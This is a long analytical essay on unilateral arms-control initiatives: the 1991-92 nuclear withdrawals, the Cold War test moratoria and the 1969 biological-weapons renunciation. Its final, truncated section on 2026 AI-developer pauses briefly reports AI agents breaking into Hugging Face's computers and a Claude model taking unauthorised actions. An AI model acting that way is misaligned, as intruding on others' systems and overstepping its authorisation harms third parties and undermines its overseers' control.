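In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began giving up thousands of nuclear weapons they already had, without waiting for a treaty. Kennedy's 1963 pledge, also made without waiting for a treaty, had only been a promise not to restart tests that neither country was then carrying out. President George H. W. Bush announced the first cuts on television on 27 September, mainly to tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and for fighting at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev replied for the Soviet Union eight days later. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced more cuts on successive days. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs).

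The Cold War was nearly over by then. The Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance, had dissolved that spring. In July the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which limited the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. No treaty limited tactical nuclear weapons. On 19 August, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left Washington unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal.

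### The four announcements

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls the design "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own while challenging the Soviet Union to do something comparable. Susan Koch held senior arms-control posts in the US government from 1982 to 2007. The table lists the main measures in her account.

| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Bush, 28 January 1992 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
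|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground-launched tactical weapons** | Withdraw about 1,700 from Europe; destroy them and 400 more in the United States | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy a "portion" | None | Confirm Gorbachev's pledge; destroy half the air-defence warheads |
| **Naval tactical weapons** | Remove all from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half, store the rest | Remove all from the same places; destroy "some", store the rest | None | Destroy one third |
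| **Air-delivered tactical weapons** | Cancel a planned missile | Store those of front-line aircraft if the United States does the same | None | Destroy half; repeat Gorbachev's offer on the rest |
| **Alert and patrols** | Take all strategic bombers off alert, and the Minuteman II missiles that START would eliminate | Take 503 long-range missiles and all strategic bombers off alert | None | Reduce submarine patrols, already halved, still further |
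| **Cancelled or frozen programmes** | Two mobile long-range missiles; a short-range missile for bombers | A small mobile long-range missile; a short-range missile for bombers; any expansion of the rail-mobile missile force | A small silo-based missile; production of Peacekeeper missiles, W-88 submarine warheads and advanced cruise missiles; B-2 bombers beyond 20 | Production of two bombers, current air-launched cruise missiles and long-range sea-launched cruise missiles |

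Some of these measures took effect almost at once. In a longer version of her study, Koch (2012) describes how crews at an air base in North Dakota taxied their alert bombers away one by one the morning after Bush's speech. Crews did the same at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases. By that evening, the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in more than 30 years.

The Soviet reply also came sooner than officials in Washington expected. An American delegation landed in Moscow at midday on 5 October to explain Bush's initiative and urge a positive answer. Shortly afterwards, the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would deliver that evening.

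### Which steps depended on an answer

All the changes to American forces that Bush announced in September were unconditional. Only two of his proposals needed Soviet agreement. He proposed talks on missile defence and on the safe storage and dismantling of warheads, and an agreement to eliminate land-based missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Such missiles give both sides a reason to strike first, because one incoming warhead can destroy many.

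Bush also listed what he hoped the Soviet Union would do, whereas Osgood would have left the form of the reply open. Gorbachev accepted most of the suggestions about tactical weapons but was more selective about those on long-range weapons. Bush had asked him to keep all mobile missiles in their garrisons, and Gorbachev agreed to do so for rail-based missiles but made no promise about road-based ones. He also offered things Bush had not asked for, including a one-year halt to nuclear testing and a limit of 5,000 strategic warheads, 1,000 below the START ceiling.

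Two of Gorbachev's offers were conditional. He would put the nuclear weapons of front-line aircraft into storage, and destroy all naval tactical weapons, if the United States did the same. Accepting the first offer would have meant taking American bombs out of Europe, which Washington and most of its allies opposed. Koch thinks Soviet leaders probably expected both offers to fail.

In January Bush attached a condition to his largest offer. If Russia eliminated all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the United States would scrap its Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each Minuteman, and cut its submarine warheads by about a third. Within a year the two governments had turned the offer into a treaty, START II, but it never entered into force.

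Bush's unconditional cuts went ahead and his most ambitious conditional one did not. This is weak evidence against attaching conditions, because the conditional offer covered weapons at the centre of both countries' deterrents, while the unconditional cuts mostly covered weapons that the American military could do without.

### How many weapons left service

Estimates of how many tactical weapons the two sides withdrew differ widely. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group, puts the number at "perhaps 17,000". He cites estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, while the Soviet arsenal fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 weapons to 3,590 in Russian hands. These figures imply a combined reduction of between 16,905 and 23,605, and Corin's number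 is near the bottom of that range. The range is wide because nobody outside Moscow knew how many weapons the Soviet Union had at the start.

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, by Nikolai Sokov and William Potter, puts the combined American and Soviet reduction at 25,000 weapons or more. Sokov worked on arms control in the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry until 1992, and Potter directs an American centre for nonproliferation research. They cite an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991, which would have fallen to about 5,000 by the early 2000s. That cut of 17,000, plus about 5,500 from Handler's American figures, makes 22,500. Reaching 25,000 seems to require excluding weapons that Russia had retired but not yet dismantled from its remaining stock, since independent estimates put its operational stock at about 2,000.

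The American numbers are firmer. Koch reports that the whole US stockpile fell by almost half between December 1990 and December 1994, from 21,392 warheads to 10,979. She considers the PNIs largely responsible for what she calls the most sweeping nuclear reductions in history. But part of the fall would have happened without Bush's speech. Her count begins nine months before it and includes long-range warheads, and Corin notes that the United States had already retired several kinds of tactical weapon by the time Bush spoke.

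Withdrawal was much faster than destruction. Russia had brought its tactical weapons home from other countries by the spring of 1992, and by July the United States had removed all of its own from South Korea and all but some air-delivered bombs from Europe. The United States planned to finish its promised cuts by 1998 but extended the deadline twice and finished in 2003, mainly because it had limited money and capacity for dismantling warheads. For years, therefore, many of the withdrawn weapons still existed, and a government could have returned them to service.

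### Why both governments moved so quickly

Very few people prepared the initiatives. Bush asked his advisers for new disarmament proposals in early September and announced the plan about three weeks later. According to Sokov and Potter, the planners excluded even the State Department until the last moment. Allied leaders and Gorbachev learned of the plan only hours before the speech, too late for detailed consultation. The Soviet reply also came from a small team, drawn from the defence and foreign ministries. Because there was no treaty, nobody had to negotiate definitions or win a Senate vote.

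The American military had also lost interest in many of these weapons. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked his staff to study their usefulness. The study recommended eliminating nuclear artillery, which was expensive, prone to trouble, and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become more accurate. Civilian policy officials at the Pentagon opposed the recommendation. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted to ban ship-launched nuclear cruise missiles since the mid-1980s, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts. NATO allies were also increasingly unwilling to accept new ground-launched weapons.

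The sources disagree about how deeply the Joint Chiefs wanted to cut. Corin writes that Bush's cuts were deeper than those the Chiefs had advocated. Sokov and Potter report that the Chiefs' package was bolder than the final one and would have eliminated all the navy's tactical nuclear weapons, but that civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the cruise-missile warheads. Both accounts may be true if the Chiefs became more ambitious between the earlier study and September. Either way, Bush didn't face the opposition from the armed forces that disarmament plans usually meet.

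Fears about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons made the initiatives urgent. During the coup, American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan seemed likely to become independent with nuclear weapons on their soil. Tactical warheads were especially worrying because they were small, widely scattered and easy to move. Sokov and Potter add that in the early 1990s the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried to seize some of these warheads.

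Corin thinks many of these fears were exaggerated. The Soviet military shared them, and by early 1991 it had already withdrawn tactical weapons from every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also housed long-range missiles. A great many tactical weapons remained in the last three, so there was good reason to hurry.

Koch suggests that reciprocity made these republics more likely to send their tactical weapons to Russia, because Russia would destroy the weapons as part of an exchange with the United States. They might have refused if the weapons would simply enlarge the Russian arsenal. Bush's initiative therefore gave Gorbachev an argument to use with third parties, as well as reassurance. Gorbachev also needed to save money, and he hoped to raise his standing with Bush as his position at home weakened.

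Fuhrmann and Early argue in *Following START* that these conditions don't fully explain the initiatives and that Bush himself mattered. They favour an explanation based on prospect theory, the psychological idea that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. This would fit a president who feared that Soviet warheads might go missing. But Bush kept his long-range deterrent and gave up mostly weapons his generals didn't want. The military risk to the United States was therefore modest, and he may not have needed an unusual willingness to take risks.

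### Promises that nobody could check

The announcements had no legal force and provided for no inspections. Either country could abandon its pledges without telling the other, or develop new kinds of tactical weapons that the pledges didn't mention. Gorbachev had proposed turning the exchange into a binding treaty on tactical weapons, with verification, but the United States wasn't ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

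Both sides had promised to move some warheads to "central storage", but they soon found that they understood the phrase differently. American officials took it to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that would use the weapons. Russian officials meant any site run by the defence ministry department that guards nuclear warheads, including some at naval bases. Russia could therefore keep its promise, as it understood it, while storing the warheads a short drive from the submarines.

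Numbers caused a similar problem, because the presidents had mostly promised to destroy fractions of their stocks and Moscow never published the size of its own. Since 2004 Russia has said that it cut its tactical weapons by 75%. That would leave 3,750 if the Soviet Union started with 15,000, or 5,425 if it started with 21,700. Even the American figures were confusing. According to Handler, the United States promised to eliminate its whole stock of 850 Lance missile warheads, but records released later showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

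For a while the governments sent each other detailed progress reports, but Koch says the Russian ones became less and less informative until the exchange ended. In 1997 Russia and NATO began to share percentages of reduction, and that stopped in 1999 after the war in Kosovo. Outsiders then had to rely on what Russian officials chose to say in public:

- In 2000 Russia told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives.
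- In April 2004 it said that implementation was "almost complete".
- In October 2004 a foreign ministry spokesman called the initiatives a goodwill gesture and not an obligation.
- In 2007 the general responsible for the warheads said that Russia had promised a cut of 64% and gone beyond it. He added that Russia could put tactical weapons back on its ships if necessary.
- In February 2018 the foreign ministry said that the initiatives weren't legally binding but "remain fully relevant for us today".

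The first two statements are hard to reconcile. Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely finished two or three years *after* saying it was no longer bound. If so, its conduct barely followed its declarations, and a rival who watched only the declarations would have overestimated its compliance at some times and underestimated it at others.

The United States has continued to treat the pledges as political commitments, and the State Department (2020) still gave them their own section in its arms-control compliance report. Everyone Koch interviewed for her 2012 study called the PNIs a success despite the doubts about Russia. They explained that the United States had been willing to make its cuts alone, so even partial Russian compliance was a bonus. That standard is sensible for a step that is safe to take alone. But the interviewees had reason to judge the policy kindly if they helped to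 design it, and they spoke to Koch before Russia seized Crimea.

The reductions have lasted through decades of worsening relations, and Russia appears to have only a small fraction of the Soviet stock. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* quotes an American admiral's March 2026 estimate that Russia has "up to 2,000" warheads for shorter-range weapons. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number at 1,477, and the State Department reported in 2026 that it saw no sign yet of a large increase. But many of Russia's newer missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so it could deploy more nuclear weapons without building new launchers.

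### GRIT, or getting rid of surplus weapons

This exchange can reasonably be called GRIT. Bush announced his steps in public, invited the Soviet Union to respond, and began carrying them out before it had fully done so. He kept a large deterrent throughout. Gorbachev reciprocated, partly with other kinds of restraint, and a second round followed within four months. Corin also cites George Lewis and Andrea Gabbitas of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who argue that Bush made his announcement to encourage Soviet cuts rather than to publicise American ones.

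The exchange departed from Osgood's rules in several ways. Bush started with the most sweeping cut in the series instead of a modest one. This didn't invite the aggression Osgood feared, probably because the Soviet Union was in no position to take advantage. Tension between the two countries had also fallen far before the exchange began.

It is unclear which side started the exchange. According to the National Security Archive (2016), whose summary calls the result "real disarmament at lightning speed", Bush's initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. On that reading, Bush was responding late to the Soviet initiatives of the 1980s. This would support Osgood's advice to continue making initiatives even when the other side does not reciprocate, although Gorbachev nearly lost power before Bush responded.

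The exchange also ended early. Yeltsin offered to join the United States in destroying all sea-based long-range nuclear cruise missiles, ending combat patrols by missile submarines and scrapping anti-satellite weapons, but Washington accepted none of these offers. As in the autumn of 1963, the side that had made the best-known gesture became reluctant when its rival proposed to go further.

Sceptics' more basic objection is that both governments gave up only what they wanted to lose. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament and arms-control expert, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons would have become obsolete and gone anyway. Several of Koch's details support the objection. Soviet bombers weren't routinely on alert, so taking them off alert changed nothing. Moscow already planned to retire the three submarines that Gorbachev offered to withdraw, and it couldn't afford the 6,000 warheads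 START allowed. The Senate had voted earlier in September against funding any of the three American programmes that Bush cancelled.

If that is right, the steps worked poorly as costly signals, because a government planning to exploit its rival would also scrap unreliable artillery shells and missiles that its legislature wouldn't pay for. In the terms used above for fallout, the United States was better off taking these steps whatever the Soviet Union did. It didn't need to trust Gorbachev, and he could learn little from its restraint about what it would do with weapons it valued.

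But governments often keep weapons they don't want. In July 1990 NATO called for the elimination of nuclear artillery in Europe, but only as part of an agreement with Moscow, and such agreements took years. Bush dropped that condition and withdrew the shells. In 1991 the Joint Chiefs were ready to give up the nuclear cruise missiles, but civilian officials kept the warheads in storage, and the United States didn't decide to retire them until 2010.

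The PNIs therefore probably brought forward many cuts that would otherwise have come later, and perhaps enlarged some of them. The timing mattered a great deal because the warheads were in danger over the next few months, while the Soviet Union was breaking up, and destroying them years later would not have protected them during that period. The episode is good evidence that parallel announcements can help two governments do quickly what each already wants to do, but much weaker evidence that restraint by one side can make the other willing to give up something it values.

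### Later attempts

The American government tried this approach again with weapons that mattered more. In November 2001 President George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that he was ready to cut the US arsenal by two thirds without a formal agreement, and cited his father's initiatives. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty. In 2002 they signed a very short one that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads and had no means of verification.

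In January 2013 President Obama proposed that he and Putin lower the New START limit by about a third, to 1,000 warheads, through a joint declaration, which would have avoided a Senate vote. Russia refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter say that Russian officials distrust informal arrangements and are more comfortable with binding ones. They conclude that the PNIs could have succeeded only in the early 1990s, because by the middle of the decade Russia valued its tactical nuclear weapons as a counterweight to stronger conventional forces, much as NATO had during the Cold War.

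That has remained Russia's position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), American and Russian officials discussed limits on these weapons in 2020, but Russia has rejected every American effort to negotiate them. Informal restraint on long-range weapons has fared no better. After New START expired in February 2026, a State Department official denied that the two countries were quietly keeping to its limits. "I know of no such agreement," the official told an audience in Washington, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

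Russian memories of the PNIs may also discourage another exchange of such initiatives. Koch writes that many Russian officials reportedly see the PNIs as an unpleasant reminder of a time when their country was weak.

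## Initiatives that were ignored, exploited or abandoned

Advocates of GRIT usually cite the exchanges of 1963 and 1991, in which both sides held back. Three other initiatives went worse. A halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 collapsed after less than three years. The United States refused to join the testing halt that Gorbachev declared in 1985. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and secretly broke it. Bidgood and Revill (2026) compare the 1969 and 1985 cases with the withdrawals of 1991 in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

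### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union became the first to announce that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower was suspicious. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that Moscow had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests and had added "in small type" that it might test again if the United States went ahead with its own series, which was about to begin. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping then, while the United States would have had to cancel tests it had already prepared.

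The announcement still put Washington under great political pressure, as Burr and Montford recount, because people around the world feared fallout. A halt also had military appeal, since a panel under physicist Hans Bethe estimated that by the end of 1958 the United States would lead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon, so a ban would preserve its advantage. Lewis Strauss, who had recently left the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, considered a halt a Soviet triumph. Eisenhower told Strauss that the Commission's policy offered nothing but an endless arms race. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a ban began on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union didn't test either.

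The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed to finish tests that autumn, and the Soviet Union carried on after the deadline. A tit-for-tat player would have resumed testing, but Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that although the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, it would still refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet Union soon stopped, and none of the three tested again for almost three years. Eisenhower's patience seems to have saved the moratorium in its first week.

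The commitments weakened as the talks dragged on. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months over objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, *Time* reported. He then let it expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to test from the new year, promising only to announce any resumption in advance. The negotiators came close to a treaty in spring 1960, but the chance passed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May.

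Both sides also kept working on weapons. Scientists at Los Alamos ran small safety experiments during the moratorium, some of which released a little nuclear energy, according to the laboratory's report *Hydronuclear experiments*. The State Department's *List of Documents* records that on 7 August 1961 President Kennedy approved laboratory experiments of up to one ton, presumably of TNT equivalent. The next day his national security adviser asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume full testing.

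Soviet preparations had gone much further. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in two months. A week after the first test, American intelligence analysts tried to explain the decision in an estimate kept in the State Department's records, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought Soviet generals wanted to test warheads for missile defence, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong in his dispute with the West over Berlin. Workers had been preparing the test sites for many months, but the analysts believed Moscow made its final decision only in late July. They also thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

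If the analysts were right, the Soviet Union may have prepared to test in case the United States resumed, then used those preparations when the Berlin crisis made testing attractive. It may not have planned to exploit the moratorium from the start. Kennedy's officials were more suspicious. One of them says in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* that Soviet scientists must have been designing weapons vigorously since 1958. But American laboratories had continued weapons research too, so such work alone doesn't prove bad faith.

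Kennedy said on television the following March that his country now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He also rejected trying another halt while keeping American tests ready. He argued that top scientists in a free society wouldn't keep concentrating on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories couldn't stay on alert waiting for another country to break its word. If he was right, a halt was harder to reverse for the United States than for the Soviet Union, which could prepare in secret, so the option to resume testing mostly protected the Soviet Union when it should have protected both sides.

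By Kennedy's account, the damage was limited. He said the autumn tests hadn't given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, though he feared that another series might. They had raised the number of Soviet tests of one megaton or more to 30, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. The moratorium had also spared the world nearly three years of fallout, but some of that fallout was only delayed, since the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

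American policy didn't follow Kennedy's lesson exactly. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) again ruled out an "indefinite moratorium" but postponed the Nevada tests while talks continued. That June he promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and he asked for no inspectors because American instruments could detect a breach. After the treaty, the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests, though Kennedy had said in 1962 that maintaining such readiness was impossible.

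### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985 to 1987

In June 1985, Gorbachev proposed to President Reagan that both countries halt nuclear testing. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August without waiting for an answer. The halt would last until the new year, or longer if the United States joined it. Bidgood and Revill count four extensions. The Soviet Union did not test for about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union ended the halt after an American test in February 1987.

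Reagan's officials disliked the way Gorbachev announced his moratorium on nuclear tests. He made it public the day after he told Reagan, which Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called normal Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. But once Gorbachev's letter arrived, White House officials rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, as a "counter to the Soviet ploy", and publicised it just before Gorbachev could make his own announcement. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction, so each government now had evidence that the other was seeking publicity.

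The 1961 breach also counted against Gorbachev 24 years later, although he had been a student or a junior official through most of Khrushchev's rule and had nothing to do with the decision. Matlock recalled that many in the administration remembered the breach and were determined "never to be taken in again".

Gorbachev's timing also looked suspicious. Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and were asking the United States to stop before it could catch up. Eisenhower had made almost the same complaint in 1958. The United States was then halfway through a large programme to modernise its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile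 shield. They may have been partly right, because a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could hold back American work on beam weapons and weapons in space.

Distrust was probably not the deciding factor, however. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. On that view, the United States was better off testing regardless of what the Soviet Union did, so it would have had reason to continue even if Gorbachev had proved his sincerity.

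The moratorium became stronger evidence of Soviet sincerity the longer it lasted. The first five months were a small sacrifice if Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests. By the end of 1986, they had gone without test data for well over a year while the United States kept testing, and a government interested only in publicity would have had good reason to end the moratorium sooner. But Gorbachev kept renewing the same step, whereas Osgood had advised switching to a different kind, and each renewal pressed Washington on the issue where it was least willing to compromise.

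The halt may have achieved more after it ended. Experts from the two countries met six times on nuclear testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the governments agreed to begin full negotiations. In 1988 each side's scientists visited the other's test site and joined in an experiment to measure explosions. In 1990 the two governments ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject. They quote Collins, who argued that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western suspicion, and Goldstein and Freeman, who saw the effect mainly among the American public, American allies and a few officials.

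It is hard to say how much credit Gorbachev's restraint deserves. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. The moratorium may have made talks easier to start, but Gorbachev had to accept Reagan's agenda, and the later agreements dealt with measuring tests better rather than stopping them. In a comment published with the study, the arms-control scholar Tong Zhao credits the Reagan administration with engaging Moscow on the technical obstacles instead of dismissing Gorbachev's offer.

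In October 1991 Gorbachev declared another one-year halt to nuclear testing as part of his reply to President Bush. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, this halt and Yeltsin's extension of it prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill suspending tests. The bill became law in October 1992, and the United States hasn't carried out a nuclear test explosion since. Gorbachev had taken much the same step six years earlier with less success, but by 1991 the Cold War was nearly over and the United States had largely finished its build-up.

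### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its biological research to defences such as vaccines. He told the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks and supported the principles of a British draft treaty. He didn't make any of this depend on the Soviet Union, and he seems not to have discussed it with Moscow first.

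Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons had little to do with reassuring a rival. The United States faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition demanding a review of its policy. Officials also worried that biological weapons could spread to many countries because they were relatively cheap to make. Nixon's scientific advisers reported that the weapons acted slowly, spoiled in storage and had unpredictable effects. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great", since the country had a huge nuclear arsenal. The United States kept its chemical weapons, which it valued more.

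The biological weapons Nixon gave up apparently worked, but his country didn't need them. Trials on land and at sea had persuaded the US army that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack.

The United States then tried to show that it was keeping its word. From July 1971 it destroyed its stocks and converted the buildings, with wide press coverage, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one converted site. Bidgood and Revill call this "demonstrative verification", in which a country lets others see that it is complying even though no treaty requires it to.

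In public the Soviet Union responded well. It had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American diplomats had noticed signs that it might accept a separate biological ban, and in March 1971 it produced a draft of one. That August the two governments submitted identical texts, which became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They had weakened the British draft considerably in their hurry to get to talks on nuclear arms, and the convention did not provide for inspectors.

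The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

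Some Soviet officers may have doubted that American restraint was real, rather than recognising it and taking advantage of it. Sergei Rogov, a senior Russian scholar of the United States, told Western historians that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances whatever the Americans did to prove them. Some Russian writers still claim that American weapons research continued after 1969. A general who thought the Americans were cheating would have seen a secret Soviet programme as a way to keep up, which is another example of the security dilemma. This doesn't excuse the breach or make it much less dangerous to the people the weapons were aimed at.

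Cheating was easy because the same laboratory can grow a germ for a vaccine or for a bomb, and it can look like any other laboratory from the air. Christopher Park, who also contributed a comment to the UNIDIR study, warns that openness may fail to build confidence because outsiders can't easily tell forbidden work from legitimate work. A country planning to cheat could sign the convention almost as readily as an honest one, so the Soviet signature was almost no evidence that the Soviet Union would comply. The United States was protected by its nuclear deterrent and by having given up something it could spare, not by anything it learned about the Soviet Union.

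### What the UNIDIR study found

Bidgood and Revill compare their three cases on relations between the rivals, the stage of each side's weapons programmes, domestic and bureaucratic politics, leadership, and how the initiator communicated its step.

Bidgood and Revill reach eight conclusions. States often act alone because a problem is urgent or joint action is impossible for the moment. They find it hard to convince a rival that they are sincere. How they announce a step affects how the rival interprets it. Even successful steps often draw late or indirect responses. Steps seem to do better once weapons programmes have levelled off, so Bidgood and Revill are doubtful about nuclear initiatives now, when the nuclear powers are modernising. The last three are that domestic politics, the wider political moment and the leaders themselves all affect the result.

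Bidgood and Revill's practical advice is less well supported. They recommend telling the rival privately before going public, and they contrast Gorbachev's announcement in 1985 with Bush's in 1991. But Gorbachev gave Reagan a day's notice, while Bush told Gorbachev only hours before going on television. Bush's envoy and personal phone call may have helped, but Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that the two leaders also knew and liked each other by then.

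They also advise states to choose steps that involve a real sacrifice and are hard to reverse. This agrees with signalling theory, but their own cases barely support it. Nixon and Bush mostly gave up weapons they could do without, and both got a formal response. Gorbachev's long moratorium was probably a greater sacrifice for the Soviet Union, at least by its second year, but the United States kept testing.

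They also conclude that rivals must already trust each other a fair amount to interpret a conciliatory signal correctly. If so, GRIT initiatives will work worst between the enemies who most need them. India and Pakistan are a partial exception. Both stopped nuclear testing after 1998 without a treaty, and in her comment on the study, Rabia Akhtar points out that their separate moratoriums have survived repeated crises. She thinks the benefit of such steps may be some predictability and extra time, even if they never lead to negotiations.

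Dmitry Stefanovich makes a similar case for a Russian offer that failed. In February 2019, as the United States was leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and accusing Russia of violating it, Moscow promised not to deploy such missiles anywhere until American ones appeared in the same region. Washington showed no interest until early 2022, and Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Stefanovich argues that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe, though he admits the reason may have been that Russia lacked the factories to build many of these missiles.

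### When rivals reciprocated

The table sets the three cases beside the two better-known ones.

| First step | Rival's own reasons to stop | Chance of catching a cheat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Fallout, world opinion, a lead to preserve | Good, except for small underground tests | US halt after seven months; Soviet tests resumed in 1961 |
| US atmospheric test pledge, 1963 | Fallout, the spread of the bomb, a finished test series | Good | Treaty text within seven weeks |
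| US biological renunciation, 1969 | Better relations and nuclear talks | Very poor | Treaty, secretly broken |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Too weak to outweigh new weapons | Good for large tests | No halt; talks from 1986 |
| US tactical withdrawals, 1991 | Cost, and warheads at risk of theft | Poor once warheads were in storage | Soviet cuts within eight days, mostly carried out |

Four conditions seem to have helped:

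- **The rival had its own reasons to stop.** This is true of every case in which the response was more than a signature.
- **Stopping came at a convenient time.** In 1963 both sides had just finished testing, and in 1991 both had largely finished building. In 1985 only the Soviet Union was ready to stop.
- **The leaders were already in contact.** Kennedy and Khrushchev had exchanged private messages for months, and Bush and Gorbachev had worked together. Eisenhower and Khrushchev managed a halt in 1958 with much less, so this condition may be helpful without being necessary.
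- **The initiator could catch a cheat, or the rival had little wish to cheat.** Russia kept most of its unverified promises of 1991 because it wanted to be rid of many of the weapons. When the Soviet Union wanted to test again in 1961 it had to do so openly, because others would have detected large explosions. With biological weapons it had a reason to cheat and could hide it.

These five cases are a weak basis for predicting what a rival will do, because four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations. Most of the favourable conditions were present together in both 1963 and 1991, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The first condition is also partly circular, because historians infer that a government wanted to stop partly from the fact that it stopped.

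With so few cases, it is also easy to find patterns by chance. Suppose a researcher considers ten conditions that have no effect, each with a 50% chance of being present in any given case. Each condition has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the outcomes of all five cases, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 27%. Bidgood and Revill offer their findings only as hypotheses because they studied just three American and Soviet initiatives.

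The five cases aren't a fair sample either. Historians remember them because they led to a treaty, a large withdrawal or a public quarrel. Small steps that the other side never noticed would leave few traces, and nobody knows how many such steps there were.

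## The AI developers' announced pauses of 2026 and their rivals' replies

Unlike the Cold War cases, the AI developers' exchange of pauses and proposals in 2026 is still going on, so nobody can have chosen it for its outcome. Most of it took place between OpenAI and Anthropic, from August to November.

In early June neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was offering to slow down alone. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A day earlier OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting by themselves. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Anthropic's offer at the time applied only if every rival slowed down too.

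### Pauses after accidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, part of the later training that prepares a model for release.

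Two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

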